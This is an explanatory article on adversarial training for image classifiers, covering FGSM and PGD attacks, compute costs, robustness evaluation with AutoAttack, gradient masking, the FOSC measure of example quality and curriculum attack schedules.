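# Adversarial Training: Example Quality, Attack Schedules and Cheaper Methods

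## What adversarial training does and why it is expensive

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. At each training step, a search procedure alters each input, within a set limit, to make the current model perform as badly as possible, and the model then learns from the altered inputs. The method took shape in the mid-2010s, after researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test scores gave confident wrong answers on images altered in ways people could not see. Researchers still use it as the standard for judging new defences. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, argue that the field has long had an effective defence and that the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation it requires.

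An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model gets it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked GoogLeNet, a network trained to name the contents of photographs. They changed the pixel values of one picture by 0.007 on the network's own scale, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The network had classified the original picture as a panda, but it classified the altered one as a gibbon, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

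Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions. Suppose a unit adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values, so changing each by 0.007 shifts the sum by roughly a thousand times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why adversarial training searches for a harmful change instead of adding noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the researchers' ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on random noise left the error at 86% or more, and training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%.

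### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form it still has. They wrote it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E{ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change to the input. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. S is the set of changes the attacker can make. For images, S usually contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than the perturbation budget ε. This budget is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file.

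The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding, with the weights fixed, the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the altered input. If the whole expression gets close to zero, the model has a low loss everywhere within the budget, including at points that no known attack reaches, which is a much stronger property than resistance to a particular attack.

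Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, so training uses an approximate solution. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, guarantees for smooth functions that the gradient at the worst input gives a good direction for updating the weights. That guarantee doesn't hold here, because real networks are not smooth and the search finds only an approximate worst input. Mądry and colleagues found that training worked anyway, with the loss on adversarial examples falling steadily.

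### FGSM and PGD, with two steps by hand

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends a single gradient on the search:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The input gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Taking the sign keeps only the directions, so every pixel moves by the full budget. This would be the exact answer if the loss were linear across the permitted region. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues built into training, takes K smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient before each:

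xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, y)))

Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget. PGD-7 means seven such steps. (The attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed.)

Take an image of two pixels, with values 100 and 150 on the 0-to-255 scale, a budget of 8 and a step size of 4. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the changes to the two pixels, and suppose that the loss near this image is

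L = 1.4 + 0.04δ₁ − 0.01(δ₂ − 2)²

so that it rises steadily with the first pixel and peaks in the second at +2. The untouched image has a loss of 1.36. Let the random start be δ = (3, −5), where the loss is 1.03.

At the start, the gradient is (0.04, 0.14). Both signs are positive, so both pixels go up by 4 and δ becomes (7, −1). Neither change exceeds 8, so the projection does nothing, and the loss is 1.59. The gradient at the new point is (0.04, 0.06). Both signs are positive again, so the second step leads to (11, 3). The first change exceeds the budget, so the projection cuts it to 8. This gives δ = (8, 3), pixel values of 108 and 153, and a loss of 1.71. The highest loss within the budget is 1.72, at (8, 2).

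FGSM does badly on the same image. The gradient at the untouched image is positive for both pixels, so the attack jumps to (8, 8), far past the peak in the second pixel, where the loss is 1.36, no higher than at the start. More steps don't always help either. A third PGD step would overshoot the peak in the other direction and lower the loss to 1.63. Real attacks have this weakness too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, criticize PGD's fixed step size and warn that the number of steps is a misleading guide to an attack's strength.

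### Counting the passes

Each gradient requires a forward pass, in which the network computes its answer and the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per batch to update the weights. PGD-K training needs K pairs to search for adversarial examples and one more to update the weights, so Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, estimate that it takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

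Adversarial training with K attack steps takes K + 1 times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary training. For K = 1 the factor is 2, and Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, likewise count one epoch (one run through the training data) of FGSM training as two ordinary epochs. For K = 10 the factor is 11. Gowal and colleagues' basic recipe uses PGD-10 and about 78,000 weight updates, so it needs about 858,000 pairs of passes, 780,000 of them for the search. The K steps for a batch must run one after another because each begins where the previous one ended.

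Clock time departs from this count. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7, a ratio of 6.9 where the count gives 8. Part of the reason is that an attack step needs the gradient for the input only and can skip the gradients for the weights. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) puts a forward pass plus an input-gradient backward pass at about 4ND arithmetic operations, for a language model with N weights reading D tokens. The usual estimate for a full training pass is 6ND, so an attack step costs about two thirds as much as a weight update. If the same proportion held for image networks, the factors would be these:

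| Training | Pairs of passes per batch | Arithmetic, if an attack step costs two thirds of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM (K = 1) | 2 | 1.7 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 5.7 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 7.7 |

The measured 6.9 falls between the two estimates for PGD-7. Loading data, augmenting images and applying the update also take time, and none of that grows with K. This fixed overhead reduces the speedup from faster methods, as figures from Johnson and Rim show. They replace the search with a penalty on the network's response in sensitive directions. On MNIST their penalty takes as long as 2.8 PGD steps, but training is 8.7 times faster than with 40 steps, not the roughly 14 times that the ratio of steps would predict. The numbers fit if each epoch also has a fixed overhead equal to about two PGD steps.

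Lowering K is the obvious way to reduce computation, but Gowal and colleagues warn that, unless one takes special care, using fewer than seven steps often produces a model that is less robust than it appears. They found no significant gain from using more than ten. Whether a lower K seems to preserve robustness therefore depends on how one tests the model.

### Testing a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a particular attack, so the figure means little unless the attack is named. Mądry and colleagues used PGD-7 to train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The three robust accuracies are upper bounds on the network's true robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples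 that exist.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to bring that bound down in a standard way. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

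An input counts as robust only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail. The public version of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classified between 44.28% and 53.10% of images correctly under the individual attacks, and 44.04% under all four together. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 non-randomized models from published defences, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences, and passing it does not certify that a model is robust.

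Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack causes the model to misclassify. Mądry and colleagues' public model classifies 87.14% of unaltered images correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The attack therefore succeeded on 43.10% of all images, and dividing that by 87.14% gives a success rate of 49.5%.

Large overestimates of robustness often come from gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead attacks to them. Rounding can cause it. If a network's outputs are large enough, its confidence in the right answer rounds to exactly 1, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found one CIFAR-10 model with zero gradients at almost every pixel. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% against the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% against full AutoAttack. Dividing the outputs by a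 constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, made PGD much more effective.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They found no such masking in PGD training, which is much of the reason for its good reputation. They also listed warning signs: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, attacks without gradients beat attacks that use them, or a larger budget does not raise the success rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports the same problem in a newer defence, whose loss surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find adversarial examples.

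Adversarial training can by itself produce a model that looks more robust than it is. It lowers the loss at the points its own attack finds, and that loss can fall either because the worst case within the budget has improved or because the attack no longer finds the worst case. Neither the training loss nor a test with the training attack can distinguish the two, so a defence needs testing with stronger and different attacks. Gowal and colleagues trained one large model with MART, a variant of adversarial training, and measured a robust accuracy of 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under a stronger suite of attacks. When training uses a one-step attack, the model can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to PGD while still resisting the training attack, a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Weak tests can also reverse a ranking. One defence in Croce and Hein's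 list had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, against 47.04% for PGD training, but under AutoAttack it had 26.93%, against 44.04%.

Comparisons can also mislead when only one of the methods uses weight averaging, because the gain from averaging can easily be mistaken for a gain from the method. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the model's weights, updated as θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ, and uses θ̄ as the final model. The idea comes from ordinary training, where *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) reported better test results with almost no extra computation. In Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), PGD training reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack with averaging (τ = 0.9995) and 44.33% without it. Averaging lowered accuracy on unaltered images by three points and made training about 1% longer.

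### Fixed settings do not mean fixed quality

Researchers usually fix the attack strength (the budget, step size and number of steps) for the whole run. Example quality is how close a training example comes to the worst input that the budget allows for the current model. The model changes with every update, so the same seven or ten steps can come very close to the worst input in one epoch and fall well short of it in another.

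Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, found that the same attack produced worse examples later in training. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, using PGD-10 with a constant step size, and checked the examples with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which reaches zero when gradient steps can no longer improve an example. FOSC values were significantly closer to zero at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100.

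This is slightly at odds with a result from Mądry and colleagues. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, ran each search until the loss levelled off, and found similar final losses on both ordinary and robust models. That is good evidence that long searches are reliable, but weaker evidence for the short searches that are practical during training. Researchers also can't check a short search against the true worst input, because that input is unknown. AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), scores each attack against the best result that any tested attack achieved.

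If the quality of adversarial examples drifts under fixed attack settings, would training benefit from adjusting the attack as the model improves to keep quality steady? Would robustness then take less compute to learn? Researchers have also proposed many ways to reduce the compute spent searching for adversarial examples. Most of these methods do well against the attack used in training, but which keep their robust accuracy under AutoAttack or something stronger?

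## Measuring the quality of an adversarial training example

Holding example quality steady requires measuring it. The obvious measure is the shortfall, which is the highest loss the perturbation budget allows minus the loss the example reaches. The highest loss is unknown, but a much longer attack gives an estimate. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) test their models with 50 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, which takes 500 gradients per image. PGD-10 training uses 10 gradients per image, a fiftieth as many, so the longer attack is practical on a sample of images but not on every batch. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that need less computation.

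### Loss and attack success

Measuring the loss on the altered input takes no extra computation, because the weight update already computes it. For one model and one image, a higher loss is by definition a better solution of the inner maximization. Losses are harder to compare across images or epochs, because they depend on both how well the model handles the image and how strong the attack is. A loss of 0.5 may be the worst case for an image that the model handles well, or the result of a poor search on an image that it handles badly.

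A high loss also doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier that scores three classes as −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ and picks the highest score. The input (0, −1) has scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. Suppose an attacker can move the input by a straight-line distance of up to 0.8. The change (0, 0.8) gives the highest cross-entropy, 0.97, but the scores become 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. The change (0.56, 0.56) gives a lower cross-entropy, 0.91, but the scores become 0.44, −0.56 and 0.56, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class. This can happen because cross-entropy depends on the scores of both wrong classes together, while the classifier makes a mistake if either one scores above the correct class.

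Attack success would detect this case, and it also requires no extra computation, since the forward pass of the weight update already gives the model's prediction. But it is binary, so an example that barely crosses the decision boundary counts the same as one far beyond it. An attack may also fail either because the search is weak or because the budget contains no adversarial example. The second cause becomes more common as the model becomes robust, so the success rate falls during training even if the search stays equally good.

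### The first-order stationary condition

Wang and colleagues designed FOSC to judge the search itself. It measures how much the loss could still rise if it kept changing in a straight line at its current rate. Write δ for the perturbation found so far, g for the input gradient at the altered input, and δ′ for any other permitted perturbation. Then

c = max over δ′ of ⟨δ′ − δ, g⟩, where no entry of δ′ exceeds ε in size.

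The angle brackets are the inner product: multiply matching entries and add them up. Since δ is fixed, its part comes out of the maximum:

c = max over δ′ of ⟨δ′, g⟩ − ⟨δ, g⟩

What remains inside the maximum is a sum of terms δ′ᵢgᵢ, one for each pixel, and the attacker can choose each δ′ᵢ separately. The largest possible value of a term is ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by setting δ′ᵢ to ε times the sign of gᵢ. Adding these up gives ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, which is the L1 norm of g:

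c = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

If ε = 0.1, g = (2, −1) and δ = (0.1, 0.05), the first term is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the inner product is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so FOSC is 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. All of it comes from the second pixel, whose perturbation is +0.05 but should be −0.1. The first pixel's perturbation is already at the limit in the direction of its gradient. If the gradient is still (2, −1) at the best corner, (0.1, −0.1), the inner product there is 0.3 and FOSC is 0.

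FOSC is never negative. It is zero when each pixel either has no gradient or sits at the edge that its gradient points to. The two-pixel image from the previous section, with its budget of 8, has both kinds of pixel at its worst point:

| Perturbation | Loss | Shortfall | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, (0, 0) | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| FGSM, (8, 8) | 1.36 | 0.36 | 1.92 |
| Two PGD steps, (8, 3) | 1.71 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
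| Worst case, (8, 2) | 1.72 | 0 | 0 |

FOSC is at least as large as the shortfall in every row. This always holds when the loss is concave (curving downward everywhere), because a concave function lies below its tangents. The bound can be loose, though. The FGSM example and the untouched image have the same loss, but their FOSC values differ by a factor of three. FOSC measures how far the search is from converging, which is related to how harmful the example is but not the same.

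This measure takes little extra computation, because PGD already computes the gradient at every point it visits except the last, and the weight update's backward pass can supply that one. This helps explain why researchers still use it. *DAC-LoRA* (2025), a method for adapting pretrained models, for example, grades its training attacks by the same formula.

### FOSC and robustness in experiments

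To see whether FOSC tracks an attack's effect, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, attacked the test images in the same way, and sorted the resulting examples by FOSC into 20 groups covering values from 0 to 0.1. The network had lower accuracy and higher average loss on groups with lower FOSC, and both relationships were roughly linear. They also followed 20 individual images during the attack. FOSC fell steadily towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values, which makes FOSC easier to compare across images.

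Wang and colleagues also compared whole training runs, using 20 PGD steps and varying the step size from ε down to ε/8. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks, and in those runs the FOSC values from the last epoch clustered more tightly around zero. The loss distributions looked almost identical across all the runs. Each loss came from a network under its own training attack, so a good attack on a robust network could produce the same loss as a poor attack on a less robust one. When they instead varied the number of steps from 10 to 40, at a step size of ε/6, final robustness and FOSC barely changed.

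So FOSC distinguished runs that loss could not. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from a handful of settings on one small network, and the researchers measured robustness with PGD attacks like those used in training. The evidence is also correlational, so a step size that improves FOSC could improve robustness for some other reason.

### A convergence theorem and its weak assumption

Wang and colleagues also proved that adversarial training converges if FOSC stays below some tolerance γ. Let Gₜ be the gradient of the true worst-case objective at update t, out of T updates in all. Then

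average over t of E‖Gₜ‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2Λ²γ/μ

Here σ² bounds the noise from training on batches, Δ is how far the objective starts above its minimum, and L bounds how sharply the objective curves. Λ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the input, and μ is the minimum downward curvature of the loss around each input. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term. The second term is an error floor that is proportional to the tolerance and does not shrink with more training.

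The floor comes from error in the weight gradient. If the loss curves downward at a rate of at least μ everywhere within the budget, it has a single peak, and an example with FOSC of at most γ lies within √(γ/μ) of that peak. The weight gradient computed at the example is therefore wrong by at most Λ√(γ/μ). Squaring this bound gives Λ²γ/μ, and the rest of the proof contributes the factor of 2.

A loose reading of the bound suggests that poor examples do little harm early in training, when the first term dominates, and more harm later. Wang and colleagues based a training schedule on this idea. But a small gradient only means that training has nearly stopped making progress, and the theorem doesn't show that the model is robust at that point.

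It also assumes that the loss is locally strongly concave in the input, which is false for ordinary networks. A strongly concave loss has exactly one maximum within the budget, but Mądry and colleagues found many. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, at angles close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along the line between any two of them, which cannot happen if the loss is concave.

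The same conclusion follows algebraically for networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network's scores are linear in the input within small regions, and the cross-entropy of linear scores is convex. The loss therefore curves upward or not at all inside each region, and can bend downward only at the kinks between regions.

Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by linking it to distributionally robust optimization, where the attacker is penalized for moving the input. A heavy enough penalty makes a smooth loss concave, but a hard budget has no such penalty. Wang and colleagues also describe the inner problem as typically non-concave and note that it becomes more concave as the budget shrinks. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) avoids the assumption and gets a weaker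 result. It proves that, for a two-layer network with a quadratic loss, projected gradient ascent finds a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps with high probability.

FOSC can show at most that an example is a local maximum of the loss, because it uses the gradient at one point and cannot detect a higher maximum elsewhere in the perturbation budget. Random restarts are the usual remedy, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the number of restarts among the factors that affect the quality of adversarial training.

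### When a low FOSC misleads

A worse problem is that FOSC vanishes wherever the gradient does, whether the point is a maximum, a minimum or in a flat region. This is because the inner product ⟨δ, g⟩ can't be below −ε‖g‖₁, so FOSC can't exceed 2ε‖g‖₁.

This happens easily. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained an ordinary, undefended network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. It classified all the sampled training images correctly, but PGD with a budget of 8/255 fooled it on every one. The input gradient at the unaltered images had an average length of 0.0001. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gradient's L1 norm is at most √3072, or about 55, times its length. With pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale, the average FOSC of the unaltered images is then at most about 0.0002. Wang and colleagues' groups ran from 0 to 0.1, so by this measure an unattacked image would rank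 among the strongest adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein found, with zero gradients at almost every pixel, would give near-perfect FOSC values for the same reason.

A high FOSC is more informative. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that penalizes the difference between the model's outputs on the original and the altered input. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) with identical settings but different random seeds, and 7 of 10 runs showed signs of gradient masking. One normal run had an accuracy of 24.4% under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. One masked run had a higher accuracy under PGD-10 (28.7%) but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

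FOSC jumped during the masked runs, but PGD-10 accuracy showed little sign of a problem. Whenever FOSC passed a threshold, Li and colleagues added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. On the same seeds, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, which is about the accuracy of normal runs.

Li and colleagues interpret a smaller FOSC as a sign of less gradient masking. This holds for the kind of masking they studied, where the loss surface is jagged and PGD can't converge, but not where the surface is flat. A low FOSC is therefore good evidence of less masking only when combined with another measure, such as the gradient's size or the loss itself.

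### Agreement between a cheap attack and a multi-step attack

For one-step training, it matters in practice whether FGSM finds roughly the same perturbation as PGD would. One can test this with the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. If both attacks change every pixel by the full budget, a cosine of 0.72 means that they change 86% of the pixels in the same direction.

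Gomes measured a cosine of 0.72 on a network trained with PGD at a budget of 8/255, and 0.07 on a network that had suffered catastrophic overfitting. The second network classified 73% of test images correctly under FGSM but none under PGD, and the low cosine shows that FGSM perturbed the images in nearly the wrong direction. However, an undefended network trained for 100 epochs had a cosine of 0.06. A low cosine therefore shows that FGSM is a poor substitute for PGD on that network, but it doesn't distinguish a failed defence from no defence. Gomes also warns that values differ between architectures, so each architecture needs its own robust reference model.

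The cosine can underestimate or overestimate example quality. Mądry and colleagues found nearly perpendicular maxima with similar losses, so two equally strong examples can have a cosine near zero. In the two-pixel example, FGSM's perturbation (8, 8) and PGD's (8, 3) have a cosine of 0.91, even though FGSM's did not increase the loss. Comparing the two losses directly guards against these errors. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM training, the average PGD loss stayed within 5% of the FGSM loss until the cosine and robustness collapsed together.

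Computing the cosine requires running PGD, which is a drawback for anyone training with FGSM to avoid PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment is a related measure that takes less compute. It compares the gradient at the original input with the gradient at a random point in the budget, which takes two gradients and no search.

| Measure | Extra gradients per image, PGD-10 training | Extra gradients per image, FGSM training | What it can miss |
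|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 0 | How high the loss could have gone; whether the answer changes |
| Attack success | 0 | 0 | How far the example is from the worst case |
| FOSC | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Higher peaks elsewhere; vanishing gradients |
| FGSM–PGD cosine | 1 | about 10 | Strong examples in other directions; how much loss each attack gained |
| Shortfall against 50 steps from 10 starts | 500 | 500 | Peaks that the long attack also misses |

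### Whether the image still shows its class

All of these measures use only the model's outputs and gradients, so none can show whether the altered image still depicts what its label says. This property, validity, is a separate kind of quality. If an attack turns a picture of a horse into something people would call a dog, the loss may be high and FOSC zero, but training the model to answer "horse" teaches it a mistake.

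The usual budget of 8/255 is supposed to rule this out. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked whether it does in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), after their scaling laws predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Under AutoAttack, their best model correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. GPT-4 and three members of the research team then classified the 2,629 altered images that the model had misclassified, rating their confidence in each answer as low or high. Afterwards the three people classified the unaltered versions.

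The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. Their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46% if they classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly. GPT-4 correctly classified 44.12% of the 2,629 images, which gives an accuracy of 85.31% on the whole set under the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named its class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. They labelled 39% of these deceptive, meaning most of the people and the model gave the same wrong answer. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

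Three colleagues are a small and unrepresentative panel, and they sometimes misread the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs even before the attack. Comparing their accuracy on the originals and the attacked images partly accounts for those mistakes, and each colleague's accuracy fell by at least 21%. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) offers weaker support. It describes a lecture audience that saw images altered within 8/255, chose from a short list of classes, and agreed with the attacker's target.

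However, validity depends on the attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people scored above 93% on images overlaid with geometric masks that greatly reduced several models' accuracy. Conversely, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 images altered so heavily that a separate recognition model identified only about 49% of them, while the attacked model still labelled every one correctly. Those images would count as harmless by both loss and attack success.

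Adversarial examples may become less valid during training as the model improves. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary one. A search that comes closer to the worst case would then also produce more images with the wrong label. How often this happens during training is unknown, but they show one case in which the ten-step PGD attack they used for training changed an image of a horse so that it could pass for either a horse or a dog.

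## Starting with weak attacks and strengthening them during training

Curriculum adversarial training starts with weak attacks and strengthens them as the model learns. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. Wang and colleagues showed that the same attack finds better-converged examples early in training than later, so fixed attack settings tend to give the model hard examples before easy ones. Researchers have tried to reverse this order by scheduling the number of attack steps, the FOSC value at which the search stops, or the perturbation budget.

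### The case for weak early attacks

Almost any attack fools a network that has just begun training, so a long search for adversarial examples at that stage seems wasteful. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may also do harm, because very hard examples can keep the network from learning useful features or make it learn overly complex ones too soon.

Wang and colleagues tested this on their eight-layer CIFAR-10 network by replacing the first 20 of 120 epochs of PGD-10 with FGSM. The final network was more robust, and the later PGD examples were better converged: the density of FOSC values between 0 and 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. The change also cuts computation by 14%, counting K + 1 pairs of passes per batch, although they didn't report this saving. This is fair evidence that a small network doesn't need strong early examples. The evidence that such examples are harmful is weaker,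 and on their code page Wang and colleagues write only that strong early examples "may even lead to poor robustness".

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a more mechanical reason. A model with one weight θ and one input x = 1 illustrates it. The loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative, and training starts at θ = 0. If the attacker can move x by ε, the worst input for a negative θ is 1 − ε, and the loss there is log(1 + exp((1 − ε)θ)). As θ drops below 0, the loss therefore starts to fall at a rate of (1 − ε)/2. This rate is 0.5 without an attack and only 0.2 with ε = 0.6. With ε = 1.2 it is negative, so every nonzero weight gives a higher loss than θ = 0, and the best model gives the same answer for every input.

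Liu and colleagues proved that a large enough budget has this effect on any linear classifier. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but they saw similar behaviour in the first 2,000 weight updates on CIFAR-10. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less and the training error fell more slowly.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, add that a full-strength attack can push an image well past the decision boundary, among images of another class. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of a late layer. The classes were clearly separate for unaltered images but heavily mixed for PGD-20 examples, which makes those examples hard to fit.

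### Scheduling the number of steps

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) divided training into lessons. Lesson 0 used unaltered images, lesson 1 used a one-step attack, and each later lesson added a step, up to seven for CIFAR-10. During each lesson, they measured accuracy on held-out images under the current attack and all the weaker ones. Once accuracy had not improved for ten epochs, they restored the best weights and moved to the next lesson.

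The full method reached a robust accuracy of 69.27% on CIFAR-10 with DenseNet-161, a large image network, compared with 46.18% for standard PGD training. An image counted as robust only if the model classified it correctly under every attack in a set that included PGD with up to 100 steps and attacks built on other models. The gain depended on two additions to the curriculum, which on its own reached only 41.40%, worse than standard training.

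Cai and colleagues introduced batch mixing because networks lost robustness to attacks from earlier lessons. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, one network resisted PGD-6 almost perfectly after lesson 7, but its accuracy under that attack fell below 10% by lesson 9. Batch mixing puts examples from all the earlier lessons into each batch. It raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against attacks of up to seven steps from 63.85% to 73.05%, but the network's accuracy against the full set of attacks was only 1.20%.

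The other addition was quantization, which rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before it enters the network. The levels are about 16 apart on the 0-to-255 scale, so a budget of 8 leaves nearly every pixel with at most two possible values. Quantization raised the plain curriculum's accuracy from 41.40% to 61.25%, but added less than a point to standard training. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which is a common cause of gradient masking. The attacks built on other models partly check for this, but the experiments predate AutoAttack. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that others had easily broken quantization used alone. The 69% figure is therefore weak evidence that strengthening attacks during training helps.

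The number of steps is also a poor measure of example quality. Wang and colleagues point out that extra steps can overshoot the peak, and found that examples made with the same number of steps had widely varying FOSC values. They proposed scheduling FOSC instead of the number of steps.

### Scheduling the FOSC threshold

Their method, dynamic adversarial training, sets a threshold for each epoch and stops attacking an image once its FOSC falls to that threshold. With K as the maximum number of steps, the algorithm runs as follows:

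1. At the start of epoch t, set the threshold to c_t = max(c_max − t·c_max/T′, 0). Here c_max is the starting value and T′ is the epoch at which the threshold reaches zero.
2. For each batch, give every image a switch V, and set it to 1.
3. Take one PGD step on every image whose switch is 1, and clip the result to the perturbation budget.
4. Compute each image's FOSC. If it is at or below c_t, set that image's switch to 0.
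5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every switch is 0 or the attack has taken K steps.
6. Update the weights on the finished examples, and go on to the next batch.

(The published pseudocode prints the comparison in step 4 the wrong way round, but the comment beside it and the main text give the rule above.)

Wang and colleagues suggest estimating c_max from the average FOSC of a batch of weak examples, such as FGSM ones. For CIFAR-10 they used c_max = 0.5, T′ = 100, K = 10 and 120 epochs, so the threshold falls by 0.005 per epoch:

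- at epoch 0, it is 0.5;
- at epoch 60, it is 0.5 − 60 × 0.005 = 0.2;
- at epoch 100, it is 0.5 − 100 × 0.005 = 0, and it stays there.

FOSC almost never reaches exactly zero on a real image, so the last 20 epochs are in effect ordinary PGD-10 training.

The two-pixel image from the earlier sections shows how the stopping rule works. From the random start (3, −5), FOSC is 0.58 after one PGD step and 0.22 after two. With the threshold of epoch 0, the search stops there, with a loss of 1.71 out of a possible 1.72. With the stricter threshold of epoch 60, it continues, but the third step overshoots and raises FOSC to 0.54, and the fourth brings it back to 0.22. The search then alternates between these two points until it has used all ten steps, ending where it was after two. A stricter threshold therefore makes the search run longer, but it produces better examples only if the step size is small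 enough to reach them.

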